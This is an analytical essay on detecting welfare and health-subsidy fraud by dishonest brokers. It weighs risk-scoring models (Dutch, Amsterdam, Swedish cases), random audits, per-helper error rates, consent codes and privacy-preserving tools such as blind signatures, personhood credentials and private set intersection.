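The programme's 12 dishonest brokers filed 600 of the 1,000 fraudulent applications. If the detector caught these as often as the other fraudulent applications, it would flag 45 per broker. Those 45 would be scattered among 5,850 flagged applications and opened by different caseworkers. Each caseworker would check whether the person named on the form was eligible, refuse the claim if not, and close the file. The claimant might end up with a debt or a fraud record, while the broker would lose a commission and could recruit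 somebody else.

The detector would probably catch brokers' claims less often than that. Risk models learn from past investigations, and a broker who has seen many refusals, like the gang in Wood Green, knows which answers lead to them. A cleaner who forgets to declare a few hours' work doesn't have that knowledge, so a model may be better at finding her.

The programme could recover some of the lost information by grouping flags by helper. An honest helper with 50 clients would expect two or three false flags. A dishonest broker with 50 clients would have ten flags even if the detector caught only a fifth of the claims, and only about one honest helper in 6,000 would get that many by chance. This estimate assumes that false flags are random, which they are not. If a model wrongly flags migrants twice as often as other people, an honest adviser who serves mostly migrants will get many more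 flags and may look like a dishonest broker.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority did pursue helpers, with terrible results. In 2013 the press exposed gangs that had briefly brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim allowances, and the authority set up a team to pursue "facilitators" of fraud. The team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the authority stopped the childcare benefit of families who used the agency, without first establishing which of them had claimed falsely. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 of these families.

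This was part of a much larger scandal. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families, most of them with migrant backgrounds, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing document. One of its risk models treated lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

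A more accurate model would have spared some of these families, but it would not have changed the repayment rules or made officials listen to parents' objections. In Eindhoven, the authority was right to look for organisers by investigating an intermediary, but it wrongly treated suspicion of the agency as proof against the agency's clients.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a risk model, Smart Check, without these faults. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases, and it chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. Smart Check scored each new application for social assistance using 15 characteristics, none of which was gender or ethnicity, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The city gave the model's code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

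The city first tested the model on past applications, where a flag had no consequences for anyone. "Wrongly flagged" here means an expert saw no need to investigate.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
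| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. When one group has more applications that merit investigation, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot make all four measures equal across groups. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly.

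To do this, it gave more weight in training to Western applicants who had merited investigation and less to non-Western applicants who had. It did the reverse for applicants who had not merited investigation. In tests, this removed most of the gap. But when the city used the model on live applications in mid-2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than those that caseworkers had chosen. The city shelved the model that November.

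The cut-off for flagging people was probably too low, which would explain part of the failure. More than half of the training examples merited investigation, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but a low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that an agency can establish discrimination only after it has happened.

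### Sweden's secret model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency was much less open. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which parents to investigate among those who claimed money for days off work with a sick child. It refused to release the code or the list of characteristics the model used. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead got data from a supervisory body on 5,082 people whom the model selected in 2017 and 1,047 whom the agency chose at random.

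The random group made it possible to compare the model's choices with people's actual mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, it was 2.4 times as likely to flag someone with a foreign background as someone with a Swedish one, and more than three times as likely to flag people without a degree or with below-median incomes as their counterparts. Flags on people with a foreign background were also more often correct, so the agency could call those flags somewhat accurate, but not fair to the people in that group who had made no mistakes.

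The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. The first claim is plausible, but beating random selection is a low standard. The second is weak, since an investigation can leave a family waiting for money it needs, and the agency had written an equal-treatment procedure for the selections it described as harmless.

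The agency justified the model by estimating that deliberate fraud in this benefit cost 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year. Caseworkers had checked a random sample and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating intent. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as deliberate fraud. A threshold of four days would have classed just over 6% that way. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation would help fraudsters.

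Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. The welfare agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had stopped in order to assess the model against the EU's new AI law. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

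An absence record is better evidence than a risk score because it bears directly on whether the parent was off work. Checking absence records would still miss an employer who helped staff make false claims. Neither the Swedish nor the Amsterdam evaluation measured whether its model had led anyone to an organiser, since both models scored applicants one at a time.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires agencies to collect data only for a stated purpose, and no more than that purpose needs. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone, although national law can permit them with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an agency may not be able to avoid the restriction by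 involving caseworkers if they nearly always follow a risk score.

The Hague District Court (2020) assessed an entire screening system, the Dutch government's SyRI. SyRI linked records from bodies such as the tax authority, benefit agencies and municipalities. It gave people points for unusual combinations in those records and flagged anyone above a cut-off for possible investigation. The government used it only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

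The court nevertheless found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The government had disclosed neither the risk indicators nor how the model worked, so outsiders could not check it for bias, and people did not learn that SyRI had reported them. The law also allowed so many categories of data that the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that they did not cover. No independent body reviewed a project before it began. The judgment therefore does not rule out a narrower and more open system.

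The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. An authority that uses such a system must assess the risks to people's rights beforehand and provide human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

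### Britain's bank-account checks

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act became law on 2 December 2025. It lets DWP send a bank an *eligibility verification notice*, which lists criteria but names no claimants. For example, DWP might ask for every account that receives Universal Credit and whose holder has more than £16,000, the normal savings limit for claimants. The bank searches the accounts that receive the benefit and the same people's other accounts. It then sends DWP the matching holders' names, dates of birth and account details, and explains how they met the criteria.

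DWP may not ask what people bought or whom they paid, and it may not decide a claim automatically from a match. The Act currently covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. *BBW Report Stage HoL Briefing* (2025), from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, calls the power mass financial surveillance. The search covers everyone who receives the benefit, whether or not there is reason to suspect them, though the government can reply that officials see only the matches.

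On 2 November 2026 a minister confirmed that DWP had issued its first notice and expected to reach "near full coverage" in time (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A week later, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) reported that the Chancellor had abandoned a plan to let officials see the savings of people trying to claim Universal Credit. It is unclear whether the abandoned plan includes the notices, which *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) still described as current two days later.

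The checks are well suited to finding undeclared savings, but much less so to finding organisers. A homeless man recruited by a gang is unlikely to have £16,000. DWP cannot ask for transactions, so a notice will not reveal that he passes his benefit to somebody else. A check for long periods abroad might catch some accounts that a foreign gang controls. But the clearest sign of an organiser, many people's benefits going into one account, should already be visible in DWP's payment records.

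### Pooling benefit data in the United States

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share more data to find fraud and waste. He also ordered them to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. Courts have allowed some of this and blocked some. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff from the Department of Government Efficiency see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. That October, a federal judge in California stopped the Department of Agriculture from cutting funds to states that had sued over its demand for data on food-assistance recipients.

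In another dispute, a federal judge blocked immigration authorities in August 2025 from using Medicaid records from 20 states to find people to deport. In December he let them receive basic details, such as addresses, for people in the country unlawfully, but not health records. All of these orders were interim, so they did not settle whether the sharing was lawful.

### What a better model would not fix

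Some of the failures in Britain, Amsterdam and Sweden had technical remedies, such as a payroll check, a higher cut-off or absence data from employers. Other problems would remain even with much better models.

Screening can deter eligible people from applying. Someone who fears a long investigation, or does not want a bank to search their accounts, may decide that a small benefit is not worth applying for. These people never enter the agency's data, so no measure of the model's accuracy includes them.

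Data collected for one purpose also tends to be used for others, which critics call *function creep*. In 2005 Dutch officials began checking the addresses given by welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures. Those people had given the water companies their details to get running water. The Medicaid dispute is a more serious example, because people who fear deportation may avoid medical care. Making records more accurate doesn't prevent this, because it also makes them more useful for other purposes.

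Linked records are also worth more to thieves. PublicTechnology reports that organised criminals targeted about 100,000 taxpayers' online accounts at HMRC to claim false refunds, at a final cost of £56.7 million. The criminals used phishing and did not breach a fraud-screening database, but such a breach could give other fraudsters real people's details.

Finally, people need a way to challenge a flag. Sullivan, in *Benefits and banks*, an analysis for the Child Poverty Action Group, explains that British claimants can appeal against a decision on their entitlement but not against a suspension of payments. They can only ask DWP to reconsider or seek judicial review, which is hard for someone who has just lost their income. DWP will not always tell people that their bank has flagged them. The Act requires DWP to consider the information it already holds before suspending a payment, but not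 to contact the claimant first.

That omission could also deprive investigators of evidence. A recruited claimant may be the only person outside the scheme who can name the broker, and some claimants do not know that anyone has filed a claim for them. An agency that stops the payment without speaking to the claimant may never learn who filled in the form.

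## Which checks work without collecting data on everyone?

An agency can look for dishonest brokers without scoring every applicant. It already holds the applications, a record of where it sent the money, and the log-ins of the helpers who file. With these, it can examine helpers and bank accounts first, and ask a claimant for more information only when something specific points to that claim. In the hypothetical benefit programme, staff would start with 2,000 helpers instead of 100,000 applicants.

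The evidence for such checks is uneven. Field experiments support audits, for example, but there is very little on delaying brokers' commissions.

### Random audits

A *random audit* is a full check of cases drawn by chance, whatever their risk score. Suppose the programme audits 1% of its applications, or 1,000 a year, and each of the 12 dishonest brokers files 50 applications a year, all of them false. The chance that the audits miss all 50 of one broker's applications is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the chance that they include at least one is 39.5%. Over two years, with 100 applications, that chance rises to 63%.

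Catching one of a broker's false claims achieves little if the auditor only refuses that claim and closes the file. The programme also needs a rule that a false claim triggers a review of everything the same helper filed. With that rule, the first year would expose on average about 4.7 of the 12 brokers and 237 of their 600 false claims. Staff would carry out 1,000 audits, plus about 230 follow-up checks on the exposed brokers' other files. They would also review some honest helpers whose clients had lied or made mistakes.

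The detector in the screening example caught far more fraud than the random draw would, but it sent 4,950 honest people to investigators and did not identify the brokers. The random draw would audit about 990 honest people. It is also hard to game, because no answer lowers a person's odds of being selected, whereas a gang can learn from its refusals which answers raise the score in a risk model.

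The calculation assumes that staff can tie each file to a broker and that audits reveal the truth. An auditor who only rereads the papers in the file will accept a good forgery, so the auditor has to call the landlord or employer and talk to the claimant. Auditors also need a reason to report problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

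Audits can also deter. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken told some Indonesian villages that government auditors would definitely examine their road projects, instead of the usual 4% chance. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. Officials in those villages also gave more of the project jobs to relatives, which an audit of the accounts would not catch. A 1% audit rate is a much weaker threat than a certain audit, although a broker with 50 files is far more likely to have one audited than a claimant with a single file.

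Audits of American hospitals' Medicare bills provide evidence on a larger scale. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared hospitals near the borders between regions audited by more and less aggressive contractors. Each dollar spent on monitoring saved the government $24–29, mostly because hospitals stopped billing for unnecessary stays. The contractors chose which bills to examine, so this supports auditing in general more than it supports random selection.

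Many programmes already check samples of cases to estimate how much they overpay. CMS (2026) has a process for measuring improper subsidies in the federal marketplace and is extending it to state-run marketplaces. These programmes could also ask who prepared each sampled application and follow up on the answers.

### Error rates per helper

Staff can also sample files from each helper. Suppose they check five files from each of the 2,000 helpers and list those with two or more errors. If 1% of honest helpers' files contain an error, an honest helper has about a 0.1% chance of being listed, so the list would include about two honest helpers along with the dishonest brokers. The error count doesn't show which two are honest, so being listed can justify a closer look but not a penalty.

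The number of honest helpers on the list depends heavily on their clients, because people with irregular wages or missing papers produce more errors however careful their helper is. If the honest error rate were 5%, about 45 honest helpers would have two or more errors, nearly four times the number of dishonest brokers. As with similarity scores, the fair comparison is with helpers who serve similar people.

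Checking five files from every helper takes 10,000 checks, but working in stages takes far fewer. If everything the brokers file is false, checking one file from each helper would flag all 12 brokers, along with about 20 honest helpers. Checking another five files from each of those 32 would nearly always separate the two groups, for a total of 2,160 checks. A broker can weaken this method by mixing in honest work. If only one in five of his files is false, the first check has a one in five chance of finding a false one.

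CMS used a version of this method in the summer of 2026. It told 100 agents and brokers that it intended to end their access to the marketplace because they had submitted "statistically implausible rates" of applications without details such as Social Security numbers. Rupe (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge caution in the wake of CMS action against ACA* that they had 30 days to respond. A missing number is a better signal than a general risk score because it is specific and can be checked. But a broker whose clients are recent immigrants may have an innocent reason for a high rate of missing numbers. Ronnell Nolan, who heads a trade group for health insurance agents, told Rupe that earlier accusations had ruined agents who later proved innocent.

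The rate also has to be attributed to the right person. According to GAO, the broker number an agent enters on an application may belong to the whole firm, because insurers use the number mainly to pay commissions. CMS's 2026 rules made protecting that number part of brokers' preparation for the enrolment season (Rosanes, 2026, *CMS tightens ACA broker access rules before open enrollment*). The log-in used to submit the form is better evidence of who the agent was, as long as colleagues don't share log-ins.

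Pressure on one client can spread through an intermediary to its other clients. In *Heard It Through the Grapevine* (2020), Boning, Guyton and colleagues report an experiment in which US tax officers visited randomly chosen firms at risk of not handing over payroll taxes. The visited firms paid substantially more, and unvisited clients of the same tax preparers also paid slightly more. Letters sent to firms had no such effect on other clients.

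### Many payments into one account

An organiser who files in other people's names usually wants the money himself. The programme can therefore use its own payment records to count how many unrelated claimants it pays into each bank account. When the benefit goes to an insurer, as with health subsidies, or to a college, the programme can instead watch the account that receives the commission or refund.

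In 2015 the US tax authority, the IRS, began limiting electronic refunds to three per account and sending any further refunds as cheques to the taxpayer's address. This is a good design because a shared account is only weak evidence of fraud. A large family that shared one still got its money, while a thief had to collect cheques from many addresses. The same approach could protect a shelter or a carer who manages money for several people, and a register of approved representatives would remove most of the remaining false alarms.

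An organiser can respond by opening more accounts. With a limit of three claims per account, a broker who wants the money from 50 claims needs 17 accounts. Each account requires somebody willing to open it, which adds cost and another potential witness. The ghost-student cases show that organisers can find such people, and that the count of claims per account has to cover every college or agency that pays.

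### Telling people, and asking them

If people were told when a stranger switched their health plan, they could report it the same day. As of GAO's July 2026 report, the federal marketplace notified people about their eligibility but not when an agent searched for their record, enrolled them or replaced their usual agent. All three state marketplaces GAO examined notified people of a change of agent, and New Mexico's also notified them of searches.

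Honest people don't have to do anything when they get a notice, but it has to reach them. GAO found the same phone number or email address on many different people's applications, and some of these contact details seemed to be invented or to belong to an agent. A programme can look for such repeats in data it already has. When contact details change, it can also write to both the old and new addresses. A person who has never applied has no old address on file, so the programme would need to get one from another agency.

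Contacting even a sample of people can improve how officials behave, as an experiment on a payment to farmers in India suggests. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that officials in randomly chosen areas learned that phone calls to farmers would be used to measure their performance. The number of farmers who never got their money fell by 7.8%. The officials' failure was in delivering cheques, so the effect on brokers who forge claims could be quite different.

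A small bill can also alert people that they are enrolled. Partly for this reason, CMS wanted to charge people on free plans $5 a month if they had not updated their details, until they did. CMS acknowledges that a federal court put the measure on hold. Some eligible people would probably also have missed the bill and lost their insurance.

Requiring the client to confirm consent goes further than a notice because the agent can't act until the client agrees. CMS's *EDE Change Request (CR) 109* (2026) required the private enrolment websites to introduce this check by 12 October 2026. The client gets a one-time code or link that expires within 15 minutes, and confirming it authorises one agent for the plan year. Agents may not enter their own phone number or email address as the client's.

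Clients must also prove their identity first if they are submitting a new application, working with a new agent, or on an existing plan that costs them $30 a month or less. The code reveals almost nothing about a client, but the identity check comes close to mass screening of people who are new or poor. The identity check has also caused problems for honest applicants. *New ACA identity checks delay health insurance enrollment* (HPPR, 2026) reports delays, and brokers asked CMS to extend the enrolment deadlines (Bell, 2026, *Brokers urge CMS to extend HealthCare.gov open enrollment deadlines*).

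The main evidence for codes comes from California, Georgia and New Mexico, which all use them. Officials in two of those states told GAO that unauthorised enrolment was not a significant problem there, and CMS officials said the states' controls may explain the lower level of fraud. But this isn't a controlled comparison, and GAO pointed out that the states may differ from the federal marketplace in other ways.

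Codes should work well against an agent who takes over a stranger's plan. They would have done little against Lloyd and Strong, because a man bribed to enrol can read out a code, and the code doesn't check whether his stated income is true. When CMS introduced the codes, it retired both the three-way calls and its earlier block on new agents, so protection now depends heavily on the code reaching the right phone.

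### Paying commission later

Brokers file false claims because they receive the commission before anyone finds out. The marketplace allows 90 days to resolve an income mismatch. If insurers held the commission until that period ended, a broker would earn nothing from a client who never sent the required documents. If a false enrolment pays $200 in commission and has a 60% chance of being cancelled during the delay, its expected value to the broker falls from $200 to $80.

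Private Medicare plans already have a similar rule. Insurers generally have to recover an agent's commission if the client leaves within three months. Recovering money is harder than withholding it, though, because a dishonest broker may have spent it or closed the firm.

Delaying commissions would also hurt a small honest agency that earns most of its income in a short enrolment season. Holding back only the commissions on unresolved claims would reduce that harm. An organiser with good forgeries could still wait out the delay and collect. CMS may not favour a delay, since for 2027 it is dropping a 48-hour wait in the sale of private Medicare plans, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

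### Test applicants

GAO's invented applicants exposed gaps that the marketplace's own records did not show. A programme could run such tests routinely and repeat them whenever it changes a control. The new consent codes are an obvious control to test. GAO has recommended that CMS periodically review whether its controls work.

Tests can target helpers as well as software. For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), GAO staff posed as taxpayers and visited 19 preparers, only two of whom calculated the correct refund. Nineteen visits are too few to estimate a national error rate, and a wrong refund can come from carelessness. But a test client knows the true facts and hears the preparer's advice, so they can tell whether the preparer suggested leaving out income.

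Random visits by test clients would find few dishonest brokers where such brokers are rare. In the invented programme, 200 test clients sent to different helpers would meet an average of 1.2 of the 12 dishonest ones. It makes more sense to send them to helpers whom audits or complaints have already flagged. Organisers can try to keep testers out by accepting only clients who come through a recruiter they trust. Testers also have to let the broker propose the lie, because a tester who pushes for it proves little and may give the broker a defence.

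### People who know

Clients, employees and rival brokers often know about a fraud long before an auditor does. Complaints led CMS to cancel many unauthorised enrolments, and CMS reports resolving such cases in about five days on average. In 2025 it cancelled unauthorised coverage for about 250,000 people, though some of that coverage came from older fraud and had renewed automatically.

Complaints are better for choosing which helpers to examine than for judging whether a policy has worked. Becker's Payer Issues' *Unauthorized ACA enrollment, plan change complaints up fourfold since 2023* lists 258,424 confirmed complaints in 2024 and 299,604 in 2025. CMS instead reports that complaints fell 31%, from 180,750 in the first ten months of 2024 to 124,533 in the same months of 2025. The two series must count different things, since confirmed complaints should not outnumber complaints.

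Insiders have more to lose by speaking up, so the law can pay them to do it. Under the US False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15–30% of what it recovers. Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examined successful lawsuits over Medicare billing and estimated that deterrence saved far more than the settlements brought in. Unsuccessful suits may deter much less. The Treasury now also has a website with incentives for whistleblowers, according to a headline carried by Fox Business' *Trump admin puts Obamacare Marketplace agents on notice for possible violations*.

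It is harder to get recruited claimants to report a broker, because they would have to admit to a false claim. A programme could promise not to punish claimants or demand repayment from them if they come forward early and kept none of the money. It should also check each tip independently, since a rival can falsely accuse an honest broker.

### Brokers who split their filings or stay off the form

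A broker who expects reviews can file under several names or leave the helper's name off the form. Random audits would select his claims just as often, but each one selected would lead staff to fewer of his other claims. The table assumes that all 12 brokers in the invented programme do the same thing and that staff audit 1% of applications.

| How each broker files 50 false claims | Chance of an audit touching any one name | False claims exposed in a year |
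|---|---|---|
| Under one name | 39.5% | 237 |
| Under five names, ten claims each | 9.6% | 57 |
| With no helper named | – | 6 |

Splitting is therefore a serious weakness. Grouping files by whatever the broker still reuses, such as a bank account, phone number or log-in, partly addresses it. A rule finalised in January 2025 also helps. It allows enforcement against an agency's lead agent, as RISE Health describes, so a firm gains less from spreading its false claims among junior staff.

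Auditors can also ask each claimant they audit who filled in the form. If half of the claimants recruited by an unnamed broker answered truthfully, a year of audits would have a 22% chance of revealing his name. Staff would still need a detail shared across his files, or a search of his office, to find the rest of them. Paid helpers could also be required to identify themselves, which would make an omission suspicious. The American tax system has a similar rule, under which paid preparers must sign the returns they prepare. Relatives and volunteers should be exempt, or claimants may lose legitimate help.

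### When pressure on helpers cuts people off

The most serious objection is that honest helpers will leave, or turn away clients whose papers are likely to cause trouble. CMS's freeze on new brokers, which required no evidence against the people it kept out, immediately drove some helpers away. Johnny Wallin runs operations at a Texas agency that serves mostly first-generation Americans, in languages including Arabic, Vietnamese and Pashto. He told Marketplace that he had to let go of seven people he had hired for the enrolment season.

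CMS also cancelled the insurance of more than 760,000 people, calling their enrolments unauthorised, according to *CMS freezes new ACA broker registrations for 2027, culls ‘unauthorized’ enrollees* (Hughes, 2026). The agency was confident partly because these people had made no medical claims. But about a quarter of enrollees need no care in a given year, according to surveys cited by Marketplace, so someone with no claims could be a phantom enrollee or simply healthy.

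CMS had reinstated only 51 people by late October. Other cancellations may also have been wrong, since a healthy person may not discover they have lost coverage until they need a doctor. Checking a random sample of 1,000 of the people affected before the cancellations would have estimated the share of genuine enrollees to within about three percentage points, provided staff could reach nearly everyone in the sample.

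Audits can harm honest claimants too. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues studied postal audits of low-income Americans who had claimed a tax credit for workers, and found that those audited were less likely to claim it in later years. Some had not been eligible, but others may have been put off by the audit. Phoning claimants, helping them with documents and paying them during the audit would make that less likely.

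An agency can also match its response to the strength of its evidence. After a statistical flag, it can check more of the broker's files while he keeps working. If those files contain several false claims, it can hold his commissions and stop him from filing new claims. His existing clients should keep their benefits while staff check each claim. These clients will need another helper, preferably one who speaks their language.

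## Can applicants prove they are real and distinct without revealing who they are?

Applicants can prove they are real and distinct with an *anonymous credential*. An organisation called the *issuer* checks who someone is and gives them a digital proof, which they can then use elsewhere without giving their name. A programme that accepted such proofs could turn away invented applicants and repeat claims without keeping passport copies, which attract thieves. In September 2026, more than 170 million scans of identity documents were on sale, allegedly from a breach at the company IDScan.net, according to McConvey's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (2026).

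### How an issuer signs a number it cannot see

The oldest method is the *blind signature*, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s for digital cash. The applicant disguises a number, the issuer signs it, and the applicant removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number.

An example with small numbers shows how this works. Maria wants a credential from her city, which has published the number 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Every result below is the remainder after division by 33.

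1. Maria's phone picks a random number, 17, and disguises it with another, 2. It calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, which leaves 4, and sends the city the 4.
2. The city checks Maria's papers and confirms that it has not given her a credential before. It signs by raising 4 to the power of 7, which leaves 16.
3. The phone divides 16 by 2 and gets 8, which is the city's signature on 17.
4. Anyone can check the signature using the published number, because 8³ = 512, which leaves 17.

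Maria can now hand over 17 and 8 as a one-time token. The city saw only 4 and 16, and it cannot trace them back to 17 and 8, because other starting numbers with other disguises would also have produced the 4. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, because anybody could work out the city's secret if the numbers were small.

### One tag for each programme

Maria can use a token only once. For a reusable credential, her phone keeps the signed number secret and sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves to a programme that she holds such a number without revealing it. Roughly, the programme sends an unpredictable challenge, and the phone computes an answer from the challenge, the secret number and new random numbers. Only a phone with a validly signed secret can produce an answer that passes the check, and the random numbers keep the secret hidden. *An Architecture for Distributed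 Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes a way to do this with existing digital ID cards in under two seconds on a modern phone.

If every proof looked new, though, Maria could apply a hundred times. So her phone also calculates a *tag* from her secret number and the programme's name, using a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The proof also shows that the tag was calculated this way, so she can't make one up.

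Suppose the city offers each resident one winter fuel voucher. When Maria applies, her phone sends the proof and her tag for this programme. The software checks the proof, finds that the tag is new, stores it and issues the voucher. If she applies again, her phone can produce only the same tag, so the software rejects the application. When she signs up for food parcels, her phone sends a different tag.

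| | Tag for fuel voucher | Tag for food parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, first application | 48213 | 90577 |
| Maria, second application | 48213 (refused) | 90577 (refused) |
| Omar, first application | 11690 | 35024 |

Even if the two programmes compared their lists, they couldn't tell that 48213 and 90577 belong to the same person. The city couldn't either, because it never saw her secret number.

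If Maria loses her phone and gets a replacement credential with a new secret number, she also gets a new tag and could claim a second voucher. The issuer needs a way to cancel the old credential, or it can make all credentials expire on the same date and have her wait until then for a replacement.

Most benefits also require more information than a voucher does. The tax office could sign a statement that Maria's income is below the limit, and she could prove that without giving the figure. But a monthly payment has to go into a bank account with her name on it. Anonymous credentials therefore suit public comments, reviews and vouchers better than they suit most benefits. They also depend on the issuer's first check. An issuer that accepted counterfeit papers like those GAO's auditors used would give credentials to people who do not exist.

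### The 2024 proposal

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed using such credentials to limit how many people one person or AI system can pretend to be online. A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, which does not reveal who. An issuer must give each person at most one, and it must be impossible to link its uses at different services, even if the services and the issuer work together. The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or forge a sound digital signature.

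Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. But someone could then hold a credential from each, and comment five times on a system that accepted five issuers. That limit would still have been a great improvement in 2017, when a teenager sent the Federal Communications Commission 7.7 million comments. A benefit programme could not afford to pay people five times, so it would probably have to accept only one issuer.

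The proposal acknowledges several risks. People without documents could lose access to services, and people who fear being traced may stop speaking freely. Issuers and large platforms could gain too much power, and people could sell or lend their credentials. In "authentication farms", real people could pass the check and then hand the account to a bot.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The largest project is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app that every member state must offer for free by 24 December 2026. Only three countries had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, and expected a launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026).

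The wallet will contain a state-issued identity that is unique within each country, which is a good basis for a personhood credential but isn't one yet. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) points out that websites can recognise a credential that a person presents plainly more than once. The wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each website, but users can delete one and get another, so a website can't hold them to a single account. The EU's reference software includes optional zero-knowledge proofs, but its reference app leaves them switched off. Digital rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track (Euronews, *One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026).

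Anonymous tokens already work on the web. Cloudflare and Apple use Privacy Pass, in which a browser sends a website a blind-signed token so that the user doesn't have to solve a puzzle. The token shows that someone solved a puzzle earlier or that the device is genuine. It does not show that the user is a distinct person, so the owner of 200 phones could pass as 200 visitors. Newer proposals would base tokens on something scarcer, such as a subscription or phone number, but as Porcelli notes, these cost a fraudster no more than they cost anybody else. In Britain, a fraudster can verify an account with a rented phone number for about ten cents.

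World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, instead uses a device called the Orb, which photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. World counts about 18 million verified people. *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb, even though the app is available in all those countries. In October 2026 World launched a check for Zoom calls and offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, observes that some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of independent demand.

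Regulators have objected to how World collects data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, finding that it did not need the face and iris images it was collecting. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority stopped it from paying people for scans because payment could undermine free consent. Another identity company, Yoti, withdrew its app from Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data, though an appeal could bring it back (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*).

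### Comparing two lists without handing them over

Credentials help only with people who enrol for them. Agencies that already hold records can use *private set intersection*, which lets two organisations learn which entries their lists share and nothing about the others. Two colleges could use it to find bank accounts that receive refunds from both, as in the ghost-student cases.

Suppose a housing agency pays into accounts P, Q and R, and a student-aid agency pays into Q, S and T. Both agencies use the same public rule to convert account numbers into smaller numbers. The housing agency's secret key is 3 and the student-aid agency's is 5. Each agency raises its numbers to the power of its key, keeps the remainder after division by 23, and sends the results to the other agency, which repeats the calculation on them with its own key.

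| Account | Paid by | Number | After the first key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Housing | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Q | Housing | 3 | 4 | **12** |
| R | Housing | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Q | Student aid | 3 | 13 | **12** |
| S | Student aid | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| T | Student aid | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The order of the keys makes no difference, so account Q ends up as 12 on both lists. With realistically large numbers, neither agency could work out the other's remaining accounts.

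An account that appears in more than one agency's records is usually legitimate, since one person can receive both housing help and student aid. Matching accounts across agencies becomes useful if each agency enters only accounts that receive money for several unrelated people.

The method has several known leaks:

- Each agency normally learns how long the other's list is.
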